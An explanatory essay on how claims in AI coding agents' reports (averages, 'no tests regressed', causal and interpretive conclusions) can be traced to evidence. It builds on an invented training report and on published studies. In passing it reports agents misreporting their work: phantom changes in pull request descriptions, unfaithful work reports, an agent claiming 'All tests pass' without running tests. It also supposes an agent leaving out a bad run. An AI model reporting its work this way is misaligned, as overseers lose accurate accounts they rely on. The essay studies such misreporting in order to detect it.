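# Attributing aggregate, negative and inferred claims in AI-written reports of AI work

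## What it means to point from a claim to its evidence

Coding agents are AI systems that edit software, run commands and carry out experiments for a person. When an agent finishes, it usually writes a short report, and developers often read that report rather than the full record of the work. Attribution links a claim in the report to identified evidence that supports it. The evidence for some claims is one line in one file. But when the agent had to compute, search, compare or judge to reach a claim, no single line supports it, and a reader needs more than a line number to check it.

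### An invented report

The following case is invented. An agent works in a repository (a folder of code together with its history) that trains a language model. It replaces the optimizer, the part of a training program that adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of examples so as to lower the loss, a measure of the model's error. In the same edit it raises the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from 0.0001 to 0.0003. Then it trains the model ten times, in five pairs, each with one run on the old code and one on the new. Both runs of a pair share a random seed, the number that fixes the shuffling of the data and other chance choices, so if all goes well only the edit differs between them. The agent also runs the repository's test suite, a collection of automatic checks on the code, once before the edit and once after. In one of the new runs the loss suddenly jumps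 at step 3,100, and the agent looks into it. Its report reads:

> The learning rate is now 0.0003. Training is 8 percent faster across runs, and no tests regressed. One run had a loss spike; the optimizer change caused the bug.

(A test regresses if it passed before a change and fails after it.)

The work leaves several artifacts behind. The diff is a line-by-line list of what the edit removed and added. Each run has a log, the record that a program writes as it goes along, here with the loss at every step. There are two test reports, which list every test with its outcome; both show 412 tests, 410 passes and 2 failures. Finally there is a results file, where the experiment stored its numbers, along with the version of the code that each run used:

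| Seed | Old optimizer (minutes) | New optimizer (minutes) | Change in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 176 | −12% |
| 2 | 210 | 189 | −10% |
| 3 | 200 | 178 | −11% |
| 4 | 200 | 182 | −9% |
| 5 | 250 | 255 | +2% |

The last column is not in the file, and a reader has to calculate it. Its five entries average −8 percent. The loss spike occurs in the new run with seed 5 but not in the old run with the same seed. So the 8 percent figure appears in no artifact, neither test report has an entry for regressions, and no log line contains a cause.

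### The "according to" test

The idea of attribution comes from research on text generation. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS). A system that writes a sentence *s* must also supply *P*, a set of parts of a body of sources, such as a Wikipedia paragraph or some cells of a table. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

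A sentence needs a definite meaning before anyone can apply the test. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a system answers "he was 25 years old", and the hearer has to judge the filled-out version, or explicature, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". To judge "8 percent faster across runs", a reader likewise needs to know what the comparison is with, whether speed was measured in minutes or steps, and which runs were included. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators decide whether a sentence was interpretable before showing them the source, because annotators who can see the source tend to forgive vague wording.

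A claim can pass the test and still be false. If the training script timed the runs wrongly, "8 percent faster" is false but remains attributable to the results file. Rashkin and colleagues intended this, and they treat the quality of the source as a separate matter.

They also allow *P* to have several parts, and allow the hearer to reason over them, including by arithmetic. In their example, the evidence gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the three *Lord of the Rings* films, and the claim is that the trilogy runs 558 minutes, a number that no source sentence contains. They list this as a hard case. The addition is easy, but the hearer must also know that the trilogy consists of exactly these three films and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical edition. Similarly, a reader can average the five percentages in the results file, but can't tell from the file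 whether the agent trained only five pairs or trained seven and saved five.

The generic hearer is an idealization, as Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge, because actual annotators differ in background and expertise. Agent reports add another problem, since the evidence can be too long to check by reading. A person can take in five rows at a glance, but to confirm "no tests regressed" from 824 lines in two test reports, they run a program that compares the reports, and so must trust the program as well.

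Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, built two scores on the AIS test when they audited search engines that write answers with citations. *Citation recall* is the proportion of statements about the world that their citations, taken together, fully support. *Citation precision* is the proportion of citations that support the statement they stand beside:

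$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations, and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement on their own. $T_{ps}$ is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does. Their example is a sentence on cycling that cites one page for better cardiovascular health and another for lower cholesterol. Both citations count toward $T_{ps}$ because the two pages support the whole sentence only when taken together.

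"No tests regressed" works similarly. Suppose the agent cites only the test report from after the edit, which shows 2 failures. A reader cannot tell whether those tests also failed before the edit, so the statement is not fully supported and the citation gets no credit. If the agent cites the reports from before and after, and comparing them test by test shows that no passing test began to fail, each report counts as partial support and together they fully support the statement.

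The precision score is there because a system could otherwise reach high recall by citing everything. The agent's equivalent would be to attach the whole session log to every claim. (The rates that Liu and colleagues measured in early 2023, 51.5 percent recall and 74.5 percent precision on average, describe products of that time.)

Trained models now often judge attribution in place of human annotators. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) criticize existing verifiers for returning only a yes or a no. Their verifier also classifies errors into six types, including numerical exaggeration, negation flip and scope inflation. The criticism seems right for agent reports in particular. If a verifier returns only "no" for the claim "8 percent faster across runs", the reader can't tell whether the average is wrong or some runs are missing, and the two problems need different fixes.

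### What one line of a diff can settle

The report's claim about the learning rate is the easy case. The diff contains these two lines:

```
- learning_rate: 0.0001
+ learning_rate: 0.0003
```

Suppose an AI reports that a diff changed the learning rate to 0.0003. The reader needs only a pointer to the changed line, which shows what the code specifies. That line would not be enough to support a claim about the learning rate a run used, because a command-line option might have overridden the setting.

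When an agent gets a claim of this sort wrong, the diff gives it away. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for such errors at scale. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project, and it comes with a written description. The study took 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and scored how well each description fits its diff:

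$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

The term $s_s$ measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed, $s_f$ whether files of the types it mentions (tests, documentation) changed, and $s_t$ whether its wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as high inconsistency, and 406 pull requests (1.7 percent) scored below that.

That rate is a rough estimate. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. Measured against their labels, the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, so about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false positives, and it missed nearly half of the real cases. If both figures held for the whole collection, the true count would be around 550, or 2.4 percent. They may well not, since the researchers stratified the labelled sample by score and chose the threshold using the same labels.

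The rate was 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot, 4.5 percent for Cursor, and under 1 percent for Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Devin, though only 220 of the pull requests came from Claude Code. Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned cases by hand. In 45.4 percent, the description claimed a change the agent had not made, which they call a phantom change. In another 22.0 percent, the description left out significant changes, and in 18.8 percent it consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text.

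Project maintainers accepted 28.3 percent of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0 percent of the rest. The whole gap can't be attributed to bad descriptions, because Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4 percent of those 234. For Cursor, Devin and Claude Code, the difference was not statistically significant. A regression that controls for agent, task type and size of change still finds an association between inconsistency and acceptance, but the study is observational.

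A phantom change is among the easiest errors to check, because the reader can open the diff and see that the change isn't there. The invented report would pass this kind of check whether or not its three harder claims were true, because its text and the diff are both about an optimizer and the score doesn't test the 8 percent claim. The low rate is therefore little reassurance about claims of that sort. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 sampled reports with the wider record of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24 percent of them.

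### Claims that no single artifact entails

Let $A_1, \dots, A_n$ be the artifacts of a piece of work and $c$ a claim in the report. Evidence entails a claim if the claim cannot be false while the evidence is true. In the learning-rate case some single $A_i$ entails $c$. For the harder claims no $A_i$ does, yet

$$\{A_1, \dots, A_n\} \;+\; \text{a procedure or a premise} \;\;\text{may support}\;\; c.$$

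The reader can run a procedure, such as "match the two test reports by test name and list every test that went from pass to fail", but has to accept a premise, such as "these five pairs are all the runs there were".

Averaging is deduction, so the results file does entail that the five pairs of times in it average to a reduction of 8 percent. But the agent's claim is about all the runs, so it also requires the premise that the file includes every run. The saved rows do not establish that, just as a list of three running times does not establish that a series has only three films.

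Such claims differ in what is missing between the artifacts and the claim, and that gives a way to sort them:

| Kind of claim | Example | What any one artifact lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jointly supported | "The four faster runs used a learning rate of 0.0003" | The other half: the results file has the times and code versions, the diff has the rate |
| Interpretive | "The new optimizer is the better choice" | A premise about what counts as better |
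| Aggregate | "8 percent faster across runs" | A computation over many records, and a rule for which records belong |
| Negative | "No tests regressed" | Assurance that the search covered everything in scope |
| Causal | "The bug stems from the optimizer change" | A run with the new optimizer and the old learning rate |

The last row shows why the paired runs do not establish what caused the spike. The runs in each pair differed in both optimizer and learning rate, and a learning rate three times as high is an obvious alternative explanation.

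Claims of these kinds make up much of what agents write. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had a language model extract about 20,000 claims from the final messages of real coding sessions. Of these, 62.7 percent asserted an action ("edited the config"), 32.0 percent an outcome ("the bug is fixed") and 5.3 percent a non-action ("did not modify the config"). An action claim can point to the command that performed the action. They note that readers most need to check outcomes, which a log of actions is least able to confirm. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass" when every command it had run was a text search over the test files. The log was enough to show that the agent had no basis for the claim, but not that the claim was false.

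Joint support also occurs in ordinary summaries. In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) used software to pick source sentences for each summary sentence and asked analysts to judge the match. Offering three source sentences seemed to work better than offering one with its neighbours, which fits their observation that some summary sentences combine two or more source sentences. The test was small, with three analysts and 30 pairings for each method.

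Earlier classifications of how a sentence relates to its source are coarser. *TROVE* (2025) has four types: quotation, compression (a paraphrase or summary of the source), inference, and other cases, such as contradiction or negation. *GenProve* (2026) uses the first three for systems that write an answer and its source links together. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three to agents that use tools. Each sentence of the agent's answer comes with a record of the supporting tool call, the evidence and the type of support. A verifier checks that the call took place, that the evidence is authentic and that the stated relation holds.

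Under this scheme, the learning-rate claim is close to a quotation, while all three harder claims would most naturally be labelled as inference. That label is correct but doesn't help much, because the reader still has to guess whether to recompute an average, search a list or run another experiment.

One of the filters that Yu and colleagues used to build their training data also works poorly for negative claims. They remove each cited piece of evidence in turn and discard the record if the answer and its source links stay the same, reasoning that the citation was probably redundant or unsupported. If one of the 410 passing tests were removed from the second report, a verifier would probably still conclude that nothing regressed, even though the claim depends on that test too.

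Other systems try to connect a claim to the work behind it after the fact. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, build a graph from an agent's session, with links such as "supports" and "checked_by" that lead from a conclusion back to files, commands and tests. A fixed program extracts the bottom layer of the graph from the transcript. A second AI agent draws the links above that layer, and the paper describes these links as an interpretation. A "supports" link from the diff to "the bug stems from the optimizer change" would therefore be the second agent's judgment that the diff supports the first agent's own judgment about the cause.

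*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) comes closer to a procedure. Its links can record the field that was read, the value, the comparison and why the result supports the claim. That covers much of what an evidence record would need, which is a structured pointer that also gives the claim's scope and assumptions. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) still lists robust claim-level provenance (a traceable history for each claim) for long agent runs as an open problem.

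A claim can belong to more than one of the five kinds. "No tests regressed" is negative and also needs two test reports together as evidence. The agent could easily have written, "This change makes training 8 percent faster without breaking any tests, so it is safe to merge." The 8 percent is an aggregate, "this change makes" is causal, and "without breaking any tests" is negative. "Safe to merge" is interpretive, because it depends on the assumptions that the test suite covers what matters and that an occasional loss spike does no harm.

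Rashkin and colleagues had annotators reject a whole output if any part of it lacked support. Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences and left finer divisions to later work. A report might say, "The new version is faster on average and passes the tests, so it should be merged." Under either rule, the whole sentence fails if the test result lacks support, and the reader never learns that the average was right. Splitting the sentence gives each part its own evidence but leaves the "so" without any. The "so" means that the speed and the tests together justify the merge, and neither the pointer for the speed nor the pointer for the tests supports that inference.

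## Conclusions drawn from several sources together

Some conclusions follow from two pieces of evidence without any judgment. Suppose the invented agent also writes, "The new run with seed 3 used code that sets the learning rate to 0.0003." The results file lists commit 7f3a for this run (a commit is a saved version of the code, with its own identifier), and the diff for that commit sets the rate to 0.0003. Neither source contains both the run and the rate, but if both are correct, the sentence must be true.

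### Minimal sufficient sets

A set of artifacts $S$ is sufficient for a claim $c$ if the artifacts together entail it. It is a *minimal* sufficient set if removing any one of them breaks the entailment:

$$S \models c \quad\text{and}\quad S \setminus \{A\} \not\models c \;\text{ for every } A \in S$$

Here $\models$ means "entails". It is enough to test removing one artifact at a time, because adding evidence never undoes an entailment. If $S$ no longer entails the claim after one artifact is removed, removing another as well won't restore the entailment.

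The exact wording of a claim determines which artifacts belong in the set. For the claim that the run *used* a rate of 0.0003, the set also has to include the command that launched the run, in case it overrode that rate.

A claim can also have several minimal sufficient sets. If the log of the seed-3 run records the commit too, the log and the diff support the first sentence as well as the results file and the diff do. An agent that cites all three files has cited one too many, but a checker can't identify the extra file by removing each one separately from the full set. The claim is still supported if either the log or the results file is removed, but not if both are. The filter that Yu and colleagues used on their training data has this weakness. A better procedure is to remove one file, put it back only if the remaining files are insufficient, and then try the next. With $n$ files, this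 takes $n$ checks and always produces a minimal set, though perhaps not the smallest one.

### Why citing everything is no answer

An agent could avoid this work by attaching every file to every claim, since the full set is sufficient whenever any subset is, but the reader would then have to find the relevant lines.

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, measured how long it takes to check claims in summaries of news stories. Annotators took 31 seconds per claim when the summary cited whole passages (about 95 tokens, or word pieces, per claim) and 9 seconds when it cited short spans of text (about 22 tokens per claim).

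The short spans came from Guan's own system, CAMS. It breaks each news article into single facts, keeps the quotation behind each fact, and groups the facts that several articles share. It then writes the summary from these groups, so each sentence points to all the quotations in the groups it draws on.

Guan tested whether systems find every source of a statement, using 450 statements from human-written summaries. Human annotators had matched each statement to passages in at least two articles, and the systems had to find those passages. Recall is the share of the matched passages that a system found, and precision is the share of the passages it cited that the annotators had matched.

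| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAMS | 75 | 64 |
| CAMS without the grouping step | 62 | 31 |
| Attribute First, then Generate (a 2024 method that picks passages before writing) | 61 | 38 |
| Control: always add the second-best document | 55 | 57 |

The control adds a passage from the second-highest-scoring document to every citation, whether or not that passage supports the statement. Its recall is higher than the 2024 method's, 57 to 38, but its precision is low because nearly half of what it cites is wrong.

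These results apply only partly to agents' files, because CAMS gains recall mainly by grouping facts that several articles repeat. If three articles report the same drug recall, any one of them is sufficient, and a minimal set would cite only one. In joint support, each source holds a part that the others lack. CAMS can express this by attaching two groups of facts to one sentence, but the 450-statement test doesn't separate joint from repeated support. The test does show that a system can't get the right set of sources just by citing more of them.

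### Bridging premises

Suppose the agent responds to the loss spike by capping the size of each adjustment to the model. It trains five more runs, sees no spike in any of them, and reports, "Training is now stable." The agent could cite all five logs. The argument that this would still be too little runs as follows:

1. The logs show that five runs of one model, at one length, had no loss spike.
2. "Training is now stable" is also about runs that nobody has started. All five logs could be right and the sixth run could still spike, so the logs do not entail the conclusion.
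3. Anyone who moves from the logs to the conclusion therefore relies on a further premise, such as "a setup that gets through five runs without a spike will rarely spike". This is a *bridging premise*.
4. A reader can accept every line of the logs and still reject the conclusion, by rejecting the bridging premise.
5. The point of attribution is to let a reader check the claim. If the report cites only the logs, it gives no evidence for the premise that the reader is most likely to dispute. So the bridging premise needs a pointer too.

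In this case the premise is weak. Before the fix, one run in five had spiked. If the fix did nothing and the true rate is 20 percent, the chance of five clean runs in a row is $0.8^5$, or about 33 percent. A reader who looks only at the logs might well be impressed by the five clean runs.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the parts of such an argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). His standard example is about a man called Harry.

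| Part | Toulmin's example | The training report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda | Five logs without a spike |
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | Training is now stable |
| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | A setup that gets through five runs will rarely spike |
| Backing | The nationality laws | Spike rates from earlier experiments of the same kind |
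| Qualifier | "Presumably" | None |
| Rebuttal | Unless both his parents were foreigners | Unless longer runs or other seeds bring the spike back |

In Toulmin's model of argument, the warrant is the premise that connects the data to the conclusion, and the backing is the source one would cite for that premise. Toulmin observed that people usually state their data and leave their warrants unstated. Agents tend to do the same in their reports, since the logs and files they cite are data.

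The rebuttal matters because new evidence can undermine an interpretive claim, even one that the existing evidence supports. A sixth log with a spike in it would undermine "training is now stable", whereas the results file and the diff would still entail the claim about seed 3 no matter what other files were added. Citing a minimal set of evidence for an interpretive claim can therefore mislead readers, since an agent that did six runs could leave out the bad log and still have five that seem to support its conclusion. For these claims, the cited evidence has to include whatever the agent found that counts against the conclusion.

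### Does every premise need a source?

Someone could object that all reading relies on background knowledge. To read the diff, a person has to know that a plus sign marks an added line and that the program uses the setting called `learning_rate`. If bridging premises need pointers, then presumably so do these. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" shows that such demands can go on forever. The Tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a third, which states that the conclusion follows from the first two. Then the Tortoise asks for a fourth, which states that the conclusion follows from the first three, and so on.

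The objection rules out requiring attribution for every premise, but it doesn't show that no premise needs it. Any competent reader of a diff accepts what the plus sign means, whereas many would doubt that five runs are enough. A workable standard is to attribute any premise that a competent reader could doubt even after accepting the evidence. The boundary isn't sharp and depends on the audience, as does the judgment of Rashkin and colleagues' "generic hearer".

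People can apply this sort of standard fairly consistently when the claims are simple. Guan's three annotators had to judge whether the cited text alone established a claim, disregarding anything else they knew, and the software hid the rest of the article from them. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But interpretations are harder to check than the statements from news summaries that they were given.

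Wikipedia is much stricter. Its policy against original research forbids editors from combining material from several sources into a conclusion that none of them states. One of the policy's examples is a sentence that gives the United Nations' aim of keeping international peace, then says "but" and gives the number of wars since its creation. Even if each half has a good source, the "but" implies that the United Nations has failed, and only the editor has drawn that conclusion. The policy allows routine calculations, such as adding numbers, converting units or working out someone's age, if editors agree that the result is correct and reflects the sources meaningfully.

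The rule supports the argument about bridging premises, since it treats a citation for each half as inadequate when the joining word carries a conclusion. The exception fits too, because a sum adds no premise that a reader could reasonably doubt. (An average over runs fits less neatly, since somebody has to decide which runs to include.)

The rule is too strict for agents, though. Read literally, it forbids an agent from using the results file and the diff together to infer the learning rate behind the seed-3 run, even though that inference is as safe as arithmetic. It also forbids all interpretation. A Wikipedia editor can wait for someone else to publish a conclusion, but an agent that has just run new experiments has nobody else to cite, and the person who asked for the work usually wants to know what the results mean. The agent should therefore be free to interpret the results, as long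 as it explains how the evidence supports its conclusion and gives the reader some way to check that reasoning.

### How often the interpretive step fails

There is little direct evidence on how to attribute conclusions drawn from several sources together. The most useful is in *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an AI system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. Given a research objective and a dataset, the system spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and searching the literature, then writes scientific reports. Every statement in a report cites either a publication or a notebook, a file containing analysis code and its output. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, far more than a reader could go through without such citations.

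Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, the literature, or an interpretation that combined results. Then they asked expert scientists to mark each statement as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They ran their own analyses for the data statements and their own literature searches for the literature statements. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again for a definite answer.

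| Type of statement | Accurate | Count | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71–86% |

The paper gives the percentages, and these counts are the only whole numbers that fit them. The intervals follow from the counts by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

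The figure of 57.9 percent comes from only 19 interpretations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The gap between interpretation and data analysis is better established. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 0.02 for a gap at least this unlikely if both types were equally accurate. For the gap between interpretation and literature statements, the probability is about 0.10, which is weak evidence. Both calculations treat the statements as independent, but the statements come from only three reports, which the developers chose as representative. The results also describe only one system, as it was in late 2025.

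When judging interpretations, the experts had to assume that the reported results were correct and decide only whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference from them. So 57.9 percent is an estimate of how often such inferences are reasonable. An interpretation could pass this test and still be false because the analysis behind it was wrong. If each interpretation relied on one analysis, and the two kinds of error were independent, only about half of the interpretations ($0.579 \times 0.855 \approx 0.50$) would be reasonable inferences from correct analyses.

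Two of the published examples of what the experts judged come from an experiment in which researchers activated certain neurons in two groups of mice, then let one group cool down and kept the other warm. Two substances in the brain, betaine and carnosine, rose together only in the cooled mice. Kosmos concluded that the effect depended on temperature and was not due to the neurons alone. The expert accepted this because both groups had the same activation and the key difference between them was temperature, so the design of the experiment supports the conclusion.

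The other conclusion failed. In one class of membrane fats, the polyunsaturated share was 31.0 percent in the cooled mice, 30.6 percent in untreated mice and 30.0 percent in the warm ones. Kosmos concluded that this shift was an adaptation to cold that could help preserve cell membrane function. The expert accepted without a source that polyunsaturated fats keep membranes fluid at low temperatures, but did not accept that so small a shift was large enough to matter. The untreated mice also counted against the idea. The expert therefore asked for evidence for the doubtful premise but not for the textbook one, which is roughly the standard proposed above.

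Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the membrane example fits that explanation. They also report that a typical narrative in a Kosmos report contains 25 claims. If the mix of claims and the error rates in the sample held generally, about five of the 25 would be interpretations, all with citations, and about two of those five would fail.

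Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested the bridging premises more directly in *When AI Does Science*, an outside check of Kosmos. They gave the system three problems in radiation biology, reconstructed its analyses, and compared the findings with what random sets of genes would produce. If random genes do about as well as the ones Kosmos picked, the finding gives no reason to single those genes out, even if every number in it is correct. One hypothesis was well supported, one was plausible but uncertain, and one was false. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but the comparison with random genes is a good example of how a bridging premise can be backed, because a reader can rerun it.

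### Scope expansion

Scope expansion is the error of restating a limited finding as a general one. The invented agent timed five pairs of runs of a single model. If it writes that "the new optimizer trains models faster", it assumes without evidence that other models would behave like this one. The agent can fix the sentence by finding that evidence or by narrowing the claim to "this model trained faster in four of five pairs". Narrowing usually takes less work, but if the agent narrows every claim, readers have to draw all the conclusions themselves.

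The error is easy to miss because the cited sources are on topic and broadly support the conclusion, and the only fault is a missing qualification. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that includes this error. A judge, also a language model, receives a question, the web documents that a search agent retrieved, and the agent's answer with its citations. It makes a series of checks and stops at the first failure. Zhao and colleagues first examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which an automated checker had already accepted as correct.

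| Check | What the answer has to do | Answers that failed here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cite an existing, relevant document for its core claim | 23 |
| 2 | Cite at least two sources that support the claim | 4 |
| 3 | Cite sources whose evidence has at least two separate origins | 85 |
| 4 | Notice any conflict between the sources | 32 |
| 5, if the sources agree | Keep to their scope and qualifications | 9 |
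| 5, if they conflict | Name which source takes which position | 16 |
| 6 | Weigh the sources by authority, date and consistency | 2 |
| | *Passed every check* | *85* |

The instructions for the scope check give examples of scope expansion. An answer might recommend a treatment for all patients when the sources support it only for early-stage patients, or present a fact about one region as true of the whole world.

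Only 90 of the 256 answers reached the scope check, and nine of those 90 failed it. Besides scope expansion, the check rejects answers that are too cautious or that confuse technical terms, and Zhao and colleagues do not count these separately. Scope expansion therefore affected at most 10 percent of the 90 answers, according to the judge.

The 85 answers that failed the third check matter for agents' reports too. They cited several web pages whose evidence came from a single origin, such as one press release. A training log, a results file computed from the log and a chart drawn from the results file also have a single origin. If the timer was wrong, all three are wrong, however many of them the agent cites. The same limit applies to part of the Kosmos work. Mitchener and colleagues had their analysis agent test one of Kosmos's claims five times on the original data, and it agreed each time.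 That is evidence about the calculation and says nothing about flaws in the data, which is why their further test on data from another source was worth more. (The demand for two sources shouldn't carry over to claims that one line of a diff can settle, of course.)

Real answers contained too few failures at the later checks to test judges on, so Zhao and colleagues constructed more. They took real questions with their retrieved documents, added documents where a case needed them, and rewrote the answers so that each would fail at a chosen check or pass them all. Three leading language models screened the cases, and human experts decided which to keep. The benchmark has 1,160 cases, of which 105 should fail the scope check and 114 should pass it.

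GLM-5.3-Flash, the best judge without special training, gave the right final verdict in 86.6 percent of cases. Training on separately constructed cases raised a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 38.3 to 83.9 percent. The scope check was still that model's weakest, with a macro F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.71, compared with 0.98 for checking whether an answer names the source of each conflicting position. This is probably because a judge can see whether an answer names its sources, but has to understand the subject to know whether a missing qualification matters.

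Zhao and colleagues then used the trained judge to reward another model for better-grounded answers to questions with fixed search results. A separate judge labelled each answer with the number of the first check it failed, or 7 if it passed them all. Across 512 questions, the average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, with most of the gain coming from the early checks. Before training, 98 answers reached the fifth check and 53 (54 percent) failed it. After training, 206 reached it and 123 (60 percent) failed. The comparison is rough because these totals combine both versions of the fifth check and the set of answers that reached it changed. Still, training improved the model's citations without visibly improving how it handled what the sources jointly supported.

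## Aggregate claims such as "8 percent faster across runs"

"This model trained faster in four of five pairs" is a modest claim, but no file contains it. Someone has to compare ten training times and count. "Training is 8 percent faster across runs" takes more arithmetic and leaves more unsaid. Both are aggregate claims: each is the result of applying a function to a selected set of records. When the claim compares new code with old, the number $v$ in it has this form:

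$$v = T\big(\{(m(b_i),\, m(r_i)) : i \in S\}\big)$$

Here $S$ is the selection, the set of comparisons included. The metric $m$ is the quantity measured for each run, such as hours. Each new run $r_i$ is compared with a baseline run $b_i$. The estimator $T$ is the rule that turns the measurements into one number. Changing the selection, metric, baselines or estimator can change $v$ even if the arithmetic is correct, and a reader who sees only "8 percent" can't recover any of them.

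### Eight, ten, eleven or twenty percent

In the invented report, the 8 percent was the mean of five percentages. Total training time fell from 1,060 to 980 minutes, or 7.5 percent, so the mean and the total nearly agree. They agree because the runs were about equally long. Suppose instead that the agent had timed five training jobs of very different sizes:

| Pair | Old code (hours) | New code (hours) | New ÷ old |
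| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 20 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| *Total* | *100* | *92* | *0.92* |

Comparing the total times gives a 8 percent reduction in training time. The mean of the five ratios is 0.89, an 11 percent reduction, and their median is 0.90, a 10 percent reduction. An agent could also compare the medians of the two columns. The median old job took 20 hours and the median new job took 16, a 20 percent reduction.

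The total and the mean of the ratios differ because they weight the jobs differently. In the total, each ratio counts in proportion to the length of the old run, so the 40-hour job, which didn't speed up at all, has 40 percent of the weight. In the mean of the ratios it has 20 percent. Someone who pays for computing by the hour and will run the same mix of jobs again wants the total. Someone about to start one job of unknown size is probably better served by the ratios. (Where old and new runs don't come in pairs, the weighting matters even more, since pooling can reverse a trend that holds within every group.)

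The baseline matters as much as the estimator. If a colleague has already found a setting that cuts the old code's total runtime to 95 hours, the gain over the best available old version is about 3 percent.

"Training is 8 percent faster" also sounds like a claim about future jobs, so the reader needs to know how much the result would vary. The ratios have a standard deviation of 0.089, so the standard error of their mean is $0.089/\sqrt{5} = 0.04$. With five values, the 95 percent interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way, from about 0.78 to 1.00. The five pairs are therefore compatible with anything from a 22 percent saving to practically none. This calculation assumes that the five jobs are a random sample of the jobs that matter and that the ratios are roughly normally distributed, and the table can't establish either assumption.

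### The sixth pair

Suppose there was a sixth pair, in which the old code took 20 hours. The run with the new code crashed partway, the agent restarted it, and it took 28 hours in total.

| Calculation | Five pairs | Six pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total time | 8% less | No change (120 hours each) |
| Mean of the ratios | 11% less | 2.5% less |
| Median of the ratios | 10% less | 7.5% less |
| Ratio of the median times | 20% less | 12.5% less |

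One run removes the whole saving in total time. The interval for the mean ratio widens to about 0.74 to 1.21, so it now includes a substantial slowdown.

Leaving the pair out is reasonable if, say, a disk failed, because the crash could just as well have hit the old code and it would be unfair to count the lost hours against the new code. But if the new code crashed because it needs more memory, the change caused the lost hours, and leaving them out hides that. The choice depends on why the run crashed, which is a causal question. Either way, the agent can accurately report "8 percent less total time over the five pairs that finished without a restart; with the sixth, no change". "Across runs" could describe five pairs or six, so a reader has no reason to suspect that a sixth exists.

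### Less time and higher throughput

"Faster" can mean that a job takes less time or that a machine does more work per hour, and the percentages differ. If a job that took 100 hours now takes 92, the time falls by 8 percent, but throughput rises by $100/92 - 1$, or 8.7 percent. The gap grows with the size of the effect. Halving the time doubles the throughput, so the same change can be reported as "50 percent faster" or "100 percent faster".

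Averaging makes the problem worse because the result depends on which way the ratios are taken. In the five-pair table, the mean time ratio is 0.89, and its inverse is 1.124. If the agent instead converts each pair to a throughput ratio before averaging, it gets 1.133. With a wider spread, the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose one job takes half as long on the new code and another takes twice as long. The average of new time over old time is $(0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25$, so the new code appears 25 percent slower, but the average of old over new is also 1.25, so the old code appears 25 percent slower. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios, is 1 in both directions.

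The claim also needs a fixed unit of work. An optimizer may finish 10,000 steps in less time than the baseline but need 12,000 steps to reach the same loss. It is then faster per step, but may take longer to train a model to that loss.

### What a database can record about a sum

Database researchers have long studied how to trace a query's answer back to the rows it came from. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, introduced *why-provenance*, which lists the sets of input rows, called witnesses, that are each enough to produce an answer. The learning rate behind the invented seed-3 run has two minimal witnesses, the results file with the diff and the log with the diff.

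*How-provenance*, from *Provenance Semirings* by Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), also records how the rows were combined. Every input gets a label. The labels of inputs used together are multiplied, and alternatives are added. With $r$ for the results file, $l$ for the log and $d$ for the diff, the learning-rate answer has the label

$$r \cdot d + l \cdot d$$

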